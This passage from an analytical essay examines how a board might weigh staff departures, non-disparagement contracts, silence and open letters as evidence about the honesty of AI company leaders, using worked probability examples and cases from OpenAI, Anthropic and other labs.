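The two groups also know different things. Directors see the company's accounts and legal threats, so they might foresee a lawsuit. A safety researcher may know more than any director about a particular test but nothing about what the chief executive told the board.

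Directors also risk more by speaking out than AI researchers do. Eckstein and Granov cite a finding that directors who resigned in protest lost a net 85% of their board seats over the next five years. Leike publicly criticised OpenAI as he left and had a job at Anthropic within weeks. AI researchers therefore have less need than directors to invent a harmless reason for leaving, although a contract signed on departure may still keep them quiet.

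Finally, none of these studies measured honesty. A company can correct its accounts because of one bad manager, and its shares can collapse under a chief executive who has told the board everything.

### Counting the people who stayed

Press reports about an exodus usually list the people who left. A board also needs to know how many stayed, because each decision to stay is evidence too.

Here is an illustrative example with invented rates. Suppose that in a typical year 15% of senior staff leave a company with a sound leader and 30% leave one with an unsound leader. Of the eight people who reported to the chief executive on 1 January, four have gone by December. If each decided separately:

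Likelihood ratio = (0.30 / 0.15)⁴ × (0.70 / 0.85)⁴ = 16 × 0.46 ≈ 7.4

Each exit is twice as likely under an unsound leader as under a sound one, so the four exits together are 16 times as likely. Each person who stayed was a little less likely to do so under an unsound leader, and including these four lowers the ratio to about 7. Someone who counted only the exits would make the evidence look more than twice as strong as it is.

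The table gives the result for other numbers of exits, starting from a 20% chance that the leader is unsound.

| Exits among eight | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 24% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 43% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 65% |

One exit is mildly reassuring here, because even a sound leader would lose about one person in eight each year. The third and fourth exits account for most of the loss of trust in the leader.

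The figure of 7 depends on how many people would have left anyway, though. Suppose there is a hiring boom that year, and rivals' offers raise the exit rate by 20 points under either kind of leader, to 35% and 50%. The same four exits in eight then have a ratio of only about 1.5 and raise the probability from 20% to just 27%, so the board learns much less from them.

Departures are even weaker evidence when people leave as a group. If two people decide separately to leave, and two friends would have followed them whatever they thought of the leader, only the first two exits count and the ratio drops to about 1.8. If all four made a single decision to start a company, and that decision was also twice as likely under an unsound leader, the calculation has one exit and four people who stayed. The ratio is then about 0.9, so the exit and the stays together are no evidence against the leader. Real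 cases usually fall between separate decisions and a single shared one, since friends talk each other into leaving but rarely leave a job they love.

The board also has to choose the eight people before it knows who has left. Otherwise, a critic can always find a group whose members have mostly left, such as the signatories of one paper, and a defender can make departures look rarer by counting junior staff who have never met the chief executive. The board could instead choose everyone who reported to the chief executive on 1 January, which would be hard for either side to manipulate.

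Even a ratio of 7 would only be evidence that the leader is unsound in some way that makes people leave. Staff also leave leaders who are honest but chaotic, or whose strategy they think will fail. To learn why people left, the board has to look at what they said.

### Departures from OpenAI

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) gives the usual explanation, that they left over safety concerns. Other explanations are that they disagreed with OpenAI's strategy, and that founding a company let them set their own and offered the prospect of great wealth. The stated reason concerns policy, but Amodei's private records on Altman suggest that distrust may have played a larger part than the public explanation implied. Because the group left together, a board shouldn't treat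 Anthropic's seven founders as seven separate verdicts on Altman.

Three people announced their departures from OpenAI within about a week in May 2024. One of them, Sutskever, wrote warmly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI under Altman and other leaders he named, and that he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. Six months earlier he had voted to dismiss Altman, though he had since publicly regretted his part in the dismissal and may have changed his mind. Someone who read only the farewell message would not have known that he had ever doubted Altman's honesty. Bar-Hava and colleagues found the same problem with directors.

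Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns, says safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products"*. This is a complaint about priorities, and a leader can be open about having the wrong priorities. The disputed computing pledge makes the complaint more relevant to trustworthiness, though Leike did not publicly accuse Altman of lying about the pledge. His co-leader was leaving, his team was losing internal arguments, and a competitor wanted to hire him, any of which may also have contributed to his departure.

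The third was Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher. Goldman reads her statement as suggesting that OpenAI sowed division among staff who worked on ethics and safety, though the sentence Goldman quotes is about "tech companies in general". Krueger also wrote that she had resigned a few hours before she heard about Sutskever and Leike, and had made her decision independently. If so, a board should count her exit as separate evidence. Sutskever and Leike ran the same team and had the same grievances, so their exits are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

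Goldman acknowledges that Altman's direct involvement in these exits was "not clear", but finds it hard to imagine that the tone he set had nothing to do with them. That suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive's safety staff keep leaving, but it would be just as reasonable if the chief executive were honest and cared more about products than the staff did.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he called OpenAI's culture broken and argued that the company rushed from launch to launch with too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that releasing products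 and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

Robinson's published criticism is about policy, not honesty, because OpenAI openly defends the method he criticizes. But he would be an excellent person for a board to question about honesty. Someone who writes a safety report knows what the first draft said, who asked for changes and whether the final version was accurate. A director who asked him about these things might get a claim that can be checked, or might learn that the reports were fine and that he objected only to the pace.

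He also wrote that he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Growth explains much of this, so it doesn't show that almost everyone else had left. If a company becomes ten times larger in three and a half years, at most a tenth of its staff can have been there that long, even if nobody has left. OpenAI grew from hundreds of employees to thousands over roughly that period. To measure departures, a board would have to check how many people on the staff list from early 2023 were still there.

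OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at about the time Robinson resigned, and Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and the resignation. Dismissals don't belong in a count of people who chose to leave.

### Departures from the other companies

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He was worried about unsafe development and about people underestimating what AI can do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that his complaint also covered Anthropic's competitors. An objection to the whole industry is weak evidence about whether Dario Amodei is more or less honest than other chief executives.

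The response to Coxon's resignation was more unusual than the resignation itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). People who left earlier had given similar warnings, but this time important staff still at the company publicly endorsed them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

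Hubinger's reply makes Coxon's exit weaker evidence about Anthropic's leaders, because it shows that people with the same fears can reasonably stay. It also suggests that at least some senior staff feel free to criticise the company in public, which is a small point in its leaders' favour. The reply doesn't show that they have kept their safety commitments. If they had assured a regulator that a plan existed, Hubinger's remark would be evidence against them.

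Many departures come with no complaint. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would back AI safety research, and spoke warmly of Musk. Nothing he said supports a connection between his departure and the antisemitic messages that xAI's chatbot Grok had posted the month before, though an outsider might suspect one. By February 2026 at least half of xAI's twelve founders had left. Musk said that a reorganisation had meant parting with some people, so a board would first have to find out who had resigned and who had been forced out.

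David Silver, one of Google DeepMind's best-known researchers, left around the start of 2026 to found a company that would pursue his own approach to AI. An ambitious researcher might well do this under any leader, so his departure is almost no evidence about Hassabis's honesty.

Yann LeCun's departure from Meta looked similar at first. He announced in November 2025 that he would start a company to build AI that learns how the physical world works. He had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and Meta had just reorganised its AI work around a new team that was building them. That disagreement over strategy was enough to explain his departure. In January 2026, however, he told the Financial Times that Meta's published results for its Llama 4 model had been fudged a little, with different versions of the model used for different tests.

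That is an allegation of dishonesty, and a board could check it against the test records. But LeCun did not accuse Zuckerberg. By LeCun's account, Zuckerberg was upset when he found out and lost confidence in the people involved, which would make the chief executive one of those misled.

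## Why many insiders stay silent, and how to hear them safely

LeCun accused Meta of fudging results within about two months of announcing that he would leave. Many people who left OpenAI before May 2024 could not have spoken so freely, because they had signed non-disparagement agreements, contracts that forbid criticising a company or its leaders. Before a board counts complaints about a leader, it has to ask who was free to complain.

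### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a general release, which gave up legal claims against the company and included a lifelong promise not to criticise it. People who signed could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to the passage of Vox's report quoted in Willison (2024), so they could not tell a reporter why they had no comment. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

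OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at the time, and staff at such companies often expect to get most of their pay in equity. In two cases that Vox examined, the company gave people seven days to sign the papers and resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. One man who declined to sign and found a lawyer then received a different warning, that OpenAI would exclude him from future share sales. Staff of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so someone it excludes may own millions of dollars on paper and be unable to spend any of it.

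Altman apologised the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said of the clause, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then found his signature, dated April 2023, on the incorporation documents of the company that handled staff equity. The documents gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel that equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the provision dated from 2019 and staff had noticed it about a month earlier. The signature shows that Altman had a chance to learn of the clauses, but not that he read them, since chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. A board could find out more by asking the lawyers what they told him and searching for messages about anyone who had refused to sign.

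OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report. According to NBC Los Angeles, it told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed. It also released former staff from their promises not to criticise the company, and said it would remove that clause from its standard exit papers. The release did not cover people whose promise was mutual, where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Companies tend to make mutual promises when lawyers negotiate an exit, so the people still bound were probably more senior than average and knew Altman better.

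It is unclear how many people remained bound. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. A contributor to *openai fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, speculated that OpenAI might have left out prominent safety researchers. The contributor offered no real evidence for this, but pointed out that anyone still bound by the original terms couldn't say so.

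The release covered criticism but not confidential information. A former researcher may now be free to call Altman dishonest in public but still be unable to quote the email that would prove it. Outsiders then hear only the vague accusations that are hardest to check. When a group of current and former staff criticised OpenAI in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that their charges looked thin because agreements forbade them to say more. This may be right, but readers could not tell such a group from one that had nothing more to say. A board is better placed to find out, because it can have the company lift the restriction and then question the staff.

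### Other companies' contracts

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. He said that people who had signed one were free to disclose it and that the company would not enforce it against anyone raising safety concerns.

Many staff at Google DeepMind in Britain signed the clause as a condition of employment, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. The clause lasts for life. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October 2026 over Google's military work and told the BBC that she had decided to ignore the restriction. Her complaint was about policy rather than anyone's honesty, but it led colleagues to check their own contracts, where they found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, according to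 Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

Google says it does not apply the ban to former employees. It has dropped that part from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes an employee who argues that if the clause is unenforceable, "then the reason is to basically intimidate people". That doesn't follow, since companies often leave old clauses in place through neglect. But the reason hardly matters to a cautious engineer, because a spokesperson's assurance in 2026 may not be much comfort in 2030, when other people run the company and the signed contract still exists.

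### Shares, funding and reputation

Equity can keep people quiet even if no contract clause requires it, because a scandal would reduce the value of shares they haven't sold. This pressure is harder for a board to detect than a clause it can read.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, studied companies accused of misstating their accounts. These companies granted more stock options to ordinary staff during the alleged misreporting, and the ones that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations. An option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so its owner gains if the share price rises and may get nothing if a fraud comes to light.

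The three researchers concluded that companies use options to discourage whistleblowing. Their evidence is a correlation, and other factors may explain part of it. Companies with flattering accounts are often growing fast, and growing companies hand out options for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing. Staff with generous options may also have fewer grievances. Frontier AI companies routinely pay researchers partly in equity, so a board can't judge any one leader by the practice. But it should expect researchers with equity to criticise less than equally worried people paid only a salary.

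A stock-market listing weakens one of these pressures. Once any waiting period after the listing has passed, Anthropic's staff should be able to sell vested shares without the company's permission, though they will still have a reason to protect the price of any shares they keep.

People who leave to start a company also need investors. Several prominent investors told Farrow and Marantz that Altman had a reputation for freezing out those who backed OpenAI's competitors. By his own estimate, he has invested in about four hundred other companies. A founder who may want money from investors in his network has a reason to avoid criticizing him, even if he has never asked for that.

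The best-documented example of pressure on a person's reputation concerns Mira Murati, who gave Sutskever material for his memos. After the board dismissed Altman, he told her that his supporters were "going all out" to find damaging material about her, according to someone with knowledge of the conversation. Altman does not recall this. After Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and began building her own AI company, Josh Kushner, an investor close to Altman, called her. Farrow and Marantz report that he praised her leadership, then said he was worried about how people saw her and said that some former colleagues now thought of her as an "enemy".

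The two reporters describe this as an apparent veiled threat. Kushner replied through a representative that the account did not "convey full context", and Altman said he was unaware of the call. Kushner may have been threatening Murati or clumsily passing on gossip. Even if it was a threat, it is evidence against Altman only if he knew of it or encouraged it. Either way, other colleagues who hear the story may keep their views to themselves. Murati still told the reporters that everything she had shared with the board was accurate.

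Dismissals can also frighten the people who remain. Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed at about the time Robinson resigned, said in October 2026 that their dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI answered that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Staff who can't see the investigation have to guess who is right, and the cautious ones will probably say less. Even if the dismissals were justified, OpenAI's board should not take a few months without complaints as evidence that staff have no concerns.

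### Who speaks anyway

The pressures described so far all make a leader look better in public than in colleagues' private opinion. Another pressure makes leaders look worse, because someone with a grievance has more reason to call a reporter than someone who found the chief executive decent.

*Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* (Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, 2018) compared employer reviews that people volunteered to Glassdoor with reviews that people wrote in return for something. The volunteers gave more extreme ratings, both good and bad. By analogy, the people who comment on a leader without being asked may include too many enemies and admirers, and too few colleagues with mixed opinions.

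Suppose a leader has 100 former colleagues, of whom 10 are aggrieved and 90 are content. If 30% of the aggrieved and 2% of the content speak publicly, about five people speak, and three of them are hostile. A reader of their comments would think that most colleagues disliked the leader, when 90% were content. If opinions stay the same but exit agreements cut the chance that an aggrieved colleague speaks to 1%, only about one speaker in 19 will be hostile on average.

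The share of critics among people who speak is therefore a poor guide to the share among everyone who knows the leader. A critic with a grievance may still be right, since the leader may have caused the grievance by lying to them.

### When silence is evidence

People often reason that if a leader were dishonest, somebody would have said so by now. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argued in *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now* (2011) that this kind of inference is reasonable under certain conditions. There must be a source that reliably finds out about such things and makes them public. That source must have had enough time to report and have stayed silent, and the listener must be someone whom a report would have reached.

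These conditions usually hold for an earthquake in a large city, because reporters would find out within minutes and want to publish. They often don't hold for a false statement made in a private meeting, where the only possible sources are a few people with shares and contracts.

The effect of those pressures is easy to calculate. If a claim is true, *n* people know it, and each would speak publicly with probability *p*, then:

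Probability that nobody speaks = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| People who would know | Silence if each has a 5% chance of speaking | Silence if each has a 0.5% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77% | 98% |
| 20 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 61% |

If the claim were true and 100 people each had a 5% chance of speaking up, it would be very unlikely for all of them to stay silent. Their silence would lower a director's suspicion from 20% to below 0.2%, so the director could practically drop it. If fear and contracts cut each person's chance of speaking up to 0.5%, the same silence would lower the suspicion only to 13%. These results assume that nobody would make the complaint if it were false. Allowing for false complaints makes silence slightly less reassuring.

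The top row matters most for the claims a board cares about. Perhaps five people know both what a chief executive told the directors about a safety panel and what the panel decided. Even if they are fairly outspoken, they will probably all stay quiet.

The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. They have the same employer, the same contract and often the same lawyer's advice. Suppose a director thinks it equally likely that all 100 people are free to speak, each with a 5% chance of doing so, or that all are under pressure, each with a 0.5% chance. The average chance is 2.75%, for which the formula gives a 6% probability that everyone stays silent. The correct probability is 31%, the average of the two results in the table's last row. A hundred colleagues may also stay silent because nobody wants to go first.

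For these reasons, a leader may have few public complaints because of contracts or a lack of scrutiny. Complaints about Demis Hassabis's honesty are much rarer than those about Altman's. Hassabis may be more honest, but some of his British staff signed lifetime clauses, and no dispute like OpenAI's has made his colleagues' private records public. Neither fact counts against him, but they mean that the numbers of complaints about the two men aren't comparable.

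Silence is better evidence for Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back anyone's vested equity. Anyone who had lost shares would have known it and had a strong motive to say so. Reporters were looking for such a person, and OpenAI told former staff in 2024 that they could speak without losing equity. In the two and a half years since, no former employee appears to have come forward to say this happened. That doesn't show the threat to take back equity was harmless, because people who gave in to it never found out whether OpenAI would carry it out.

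### Asking everyone, with permission to answer

A board can learn more from insiders' silence if it first makes it safer for them to speak. The easiest first step is to send each current and former colleague a written release that allows them to discuss confidential matters with the board or its reviewer, and promises that doing so will not harm their equity or access to share sales. The board, not the chief executive, should sign it. A letter is useful even though whistleblower law protects some disclosures whatever a contract says, because nervous employees can rely on it more easily than on a statute.

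The board should then put the same questions to everyone who would know, instead of waiting for volunteers. This removes most of the bias toward people with strong feelings and makes disclosure more likely. If eight executives know about a false statement and each has a 0.5% chance of announcing it publicly, there is a 96% chance that all eight stay silent. If each has a 50% chance of admitting it when a reviewer asks in private, that chance falls to 0.4%, provided they decide independently. Eight denials would then be serious evidence in the leader's favour.

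An outside interviewer may hear more than a manager would. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that outsiders check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules, and suggest that staff may tell these reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. They also warn that employees may censor themselves. To save time, they suggest using a liaison inside the company, but this could increase self-censorship if the liaison arranges the interviews and reports to the person under review. The interviewer should contact people directly and see everyone for about the same length of time, so that a long meeting doesn't identify someone as a critic.

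Private interviews still require trust, and some people who spoke to WilmerHale's investigators about Altman doubted that the review would protect their anonymity. Two other methods require less trust.

### Complaints that wait for a match

Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, set out a way to help people who would complain if they knew that they weren't alone. The first person to accuse a powerful colleague takes most of the risk, while the second and third have company. An escrow lets several people go first together. For an AI company, it might work like this:

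1. A colleague writes down what happened, names the leader and deposits the account with an agent outside the company.
2. The agent records the date and tells nobody, including the board.
3. If another person deposits a complaint about the same leader, the agent checks that it meets the conditions for a match.
4. The agent then sends both accounts to the board, or first asks both people whether they still want to go ahead.

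Callisto, an American non-profit, runs a matching system along these lines for survivors of sexual assault.

An escrow also helps a board judge the accounts it receives, because the dates show that each person wrote without seeing the other's account. If two people separately describe the same false assurance about a safety test, the board can give this more weight than two accounts that appeared one after the other in the press. The board still has to ask whether the two people talked beforehand or heard the same rumour.

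How much an escrow helps depends on the number of witnesses. The next table uses two invented figures, a 5% chance that each witness complains openly and a 30% chance that each uses an escrow that releases complaints only once there are at least two.

| Colleagues who saw the conduct | At least one complains openly | The escrow releases complaints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40% | 85% |
| 3 | 14% | 22% |
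| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

The escrow is a large improvement when there are ten witnesses, but with two it is slightly worse than having no escrow, though when it works it delivers two accounts instead of one. A single witness should never rely on it, and neither should anyone who has seen an urgent danger, because the complaint might wait for years. The agent should explain these limits before people deposit anything and let them convert the deposit into an ordinary complaint at any time.

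The rule for what counts as a match also needs care. If any two complaints about the same leader match, a complaint about pay could release an allegation about safety testing, but if both must describe the same meeting, almost nothing will match. A sensible compromise is to match complaints about the same kind of conduct, such as false statements to people entitled to the truth. Two rivals could still agree to file together, or an ally of the leader could deposit a fake complaint to find out whether a real one is waiting. Both tricks would be harder if the agent interviewed both people before releasing anything.

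### Surveys that protect the people who say yes

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses a problem that anonymity alone cannot solve. Suppose a board investigates a leader whenever, and only when, a particular colleague complains. The leader can then infer from an investigation that the colleague complained, and can keep them quiet by threatening in advance to punish them for it. The paper shows that the board has to sometimes act without a complaint, or sometimes not act on one, so that the leader can't be sure whether an investigation means the colleague complained.

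A survey can apply the same idea by randomly changing some "no" answers to "yes" before anyone sees them. Every "yes" stays as it is. Anyone with a recorded "yes" can truthfully point out that the computer might have put it there.

For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues worked with a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh to survey workers by phone about their managers' behaviour. They randomly varied the survey method. Some workers answered ordinary direct questions. For others, the survey automatically recorded a random portion of answers as complaints, and interviewers told them so. The researchers also tried leaving out information that identified the worker's team, and having interviewers spend time building rapport.

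The random changes had a large effect. These are the shares of workers reporting each problem, after subtracting the complaints that the computer had added:

| Problem | Direct question | With random changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | about 14% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | about 6% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | about 7% |

Building rapport and removing team information did not significantly increase reporting, which should worry a board that plans to rely on a friendly interviewer and a promise of anonymity. The researchers could not check whether each extra report was true, but workers had little to gain from inventing harassment in a survey. More plausibly, many had been afraid to answer the direct question.

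Boudreau and colleagues also found that victims were often isolated within their teams. If the same is true of people a leader deceives, an escrow that requires a second complaint will miss many of them, but a survey will still count them.

A board can recover the true total because it knows how often the computer changes an answer. Suppose that the computer turns 20% of "no" answers into "yes" and that 36% of the records say "yes". If people answered honestly:

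0.36 = true share + 0.20 × (1 − true share)

The true share is 0.16 / 0.80, or 20%. Among 100 people, 20 said "yes" and 80 said "no", and the computer changed 16 of the "no" answers to "yes". That makes 36 "yes" records, of which 20 are real, so a recorded "yes" is true 56% of the time. The computer might by chance change 12 or 20 answers instead of 16, which would move the estimate by about five percentage points.

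The protection is partial. A leader who saw the records would put the chance that a person with a "yes" had complained at 56%, up from 20%, and would know that anyone with a "no" had not. Individual records should therefore stay with an outside firm. Repeating the survey can also expose people. If the random change is made afresh each time, someone with a "yes" three times in a row has about a 97% chance of having complained. The firm can prevent this by making the random choice once for each person and question and reusing it.

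Like a claim sheet, the survey should cover specific conduct, with questions such as "In the past year, has the chief executive told you or the board something about a safety test that you knew was false?" Even then, the answer comes without a date or a document. A board can use the survey to decide whether to look further, but it still needs interviews or records to find out what happened.

### When only a few people could know

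All these methods work better in a garment factory than in an executive team. Suppose eight people report to a chief executive and the survey produces three "yes" records. If none of the eight had complained, the computer would still produce three or more "yes" records in about 20% of surveys. A count of exactly three is 2.7 times as likely if two people really complained as it is if nobody did. That evidence is about as strong as the single accusation the director heard at the start, but it gives the director no details to check.

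Details also identify the person who gives them. If only Murati and one other executive heard a remark, removing their names from an account of it protects neither. An escrow agent can delay when the leader reads the account but can't stop the leader from recognising who wrote it. Executives know this, so they may give safe answers however carefully the board designs the survey.

A board can enlarge the group to include executives who left in the past three years, the staff who prepare papers for board meetings, and the safety researchers whose results the chief executive summarises. Some of them will have seen the same conduct and have less to lose by saying so. The group should not grow so large that most of its members have never dealt with the chief executive, since the board would learn nothing from their "no" answers, however sincere.

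Routine requests for the documents behind safety assurances can also protect a source. If the board picks a few assurances at random each quarter for a closer check, a colleague with a concern can privately tell one director which assurance to include, and the chief executive will see only another routine request. This is the simplest form of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's advice. It works with a single witness, as long as the board was making such requests before anyone complained.

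## How much weight an open letter carries

Colleagues who would be afraid to speak alone can sign an open letter together, because a company can't easily punish hundreds of people at once. But everyone who signs endorses the same words, whatever they know or privately think. A reader has to work out how many of the signers formed their own judgment and what they were judging.

### The letter that brought Altman back

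OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Greg Brockman returned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft had promised everyone a job under the two men, so the threat was believable and carried little risk for those who signed.

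In the letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces, the signers accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They also complained that the board had produced no evidence for its allegations, PYMNTS reports. Both complaints are about the directors. The signers did not state in the letter that Altman had told the board the truth, and most were in no position to, since they had never attended a board meeting or seen Sutskever's memo.

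Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Thrive Capital, Josh Kushner's investment firm, was about to complete a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees cash in shares worth millions. Farrow and Marantz report that Thrive paused the deal within hours of Altman's dismissal and suggested that it would go ahead only if he came back. Colleagues sent pleading messages to some who hesitated to sign.

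Altman knew about the letter before the board received it. In text messages that came out in Musk's lawsuit, he asked Murati whether it was time to send it. She replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors didn't care if everyone quit (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). The exchange doesn't show that he wrote the letter or pressed anyone to sign, but a board would want to know that the person a petition supports was discussing when to send it.

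Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, although they had done more than almost any other employee to bring about the dismissal. Murati's name is first on the list. In 2026 she testified that Altman had at times been deceptive with her and others (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had voted to dismiss Altman because of longstanding concerns about his truthfulness and management. He then supported Altman's return because "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, 2026). Rosemary Campbell, another employee who signed, told the jury she had feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. All three could want him back without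 believing that he had been honest with the directors.

They are only three of more than 700 signers, and they gave their reasons in a lawsuit against Altman. Many of the others probably meant what they signed. They had seen OpenAI succeed under Altman, the board had accused him in a single vague sentence, and within two days it had replaced its own interim chief executive. An employee could sincerely conclude that he was a good leader or that the directors had treated him unfairly. In *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, Brockman recalls that so many people tried to sign at once that Google Docs crashed, and that staff cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and gave speeches in one another's backyards. Brockman is not neutral, but employees who cared only about the share sale could have signed without cancelling their plans or giving speeches.

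On either reading, the letter is good evidence that staff wanted Altman back but weak evidence about what he had told the board. Suppose a director thinks such a letter had a 90% chance of appearing if Altman had been candid and an 80% chance if he had misled the board. The two chances are close because the share sale and Microsoft's offer would have existed in both cases. These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of about 0.9 for the claim that he misled the board, so the letter would lower a suspicion of 20% to 18%.

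### Honesty and policy in later letters

In June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer. Six withheld their names, according to The Hill, and the letter said some of them feared retaliation. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

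These signers had no equivalent of Microsoft's job offer, and some were criticising their current employer, which suggests that they cared a lot about the subject. But they were writing about policy across the industry and accused no particular leader of lying. Their complaint is more relevant to whether leaders accept oversight, because staff who can't talk to a regulator can't help it check what a chief executive says. A board can check the main factual claim by reading the contracts.

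A court filing in April 2025 combined an objection to OpenAI's policy with a claim about Altman's honesty. Twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit, accusing the company of abandoning its non-profit mission. One of them, Todor Markov, added a declaration calling Altman "a person of low integrity" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Markov alleged that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the company's exit agreements, and inferred that he was probably also lying about other matters, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter.

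The personal charge of lying came from Markov's declaration, though someone who read only the headline might count twelve accusers. A board could check his allegation about the exit agreements against Altman's messages. His inference about the charter is weaker than that allegation because it depends on it and adds no new observation.

Markov had conflicting interests. He worked for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. Greed is therefore a poor explanation for his declaration, though he could still have misjudged what Altman knew. OpenAI replied that its non-profit "isn't going anywhere" but did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman.

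At least four of the twelve, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, had also signed *A Right to Warn*. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that later in April 2025, nine former employees joined a group of more than 30 people who wrote to California's attorney general to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Adding up the critics across these documents counts some people more than once.

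The largest staff letters of 2026 were about policy. In February more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic's refusal to let its AI be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the number later reached nearly a thousand. Signing took some courage, because the employees were siding with a competitor while the Pentagon negotiated with their own employers. But a leader can be truthful and still sign a military contract that the staff dislike.

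In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), so their employees took little risk by signing it publicly. Even so, a copy of the list shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers stayed anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), possibly because they worried more about strangers on the internet than about their managers.

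Signatures on such a letter don't distinguish contented staff from unhappy ones. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both signed it. Two months later Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, while Hubinger agreed with his warning but stayed. Amodei's own signature is more useful to a board because it puts his position on record. If he privately lobbied against the tools he had publicly asked for, colleagues who knew could point to a specific contradiction.

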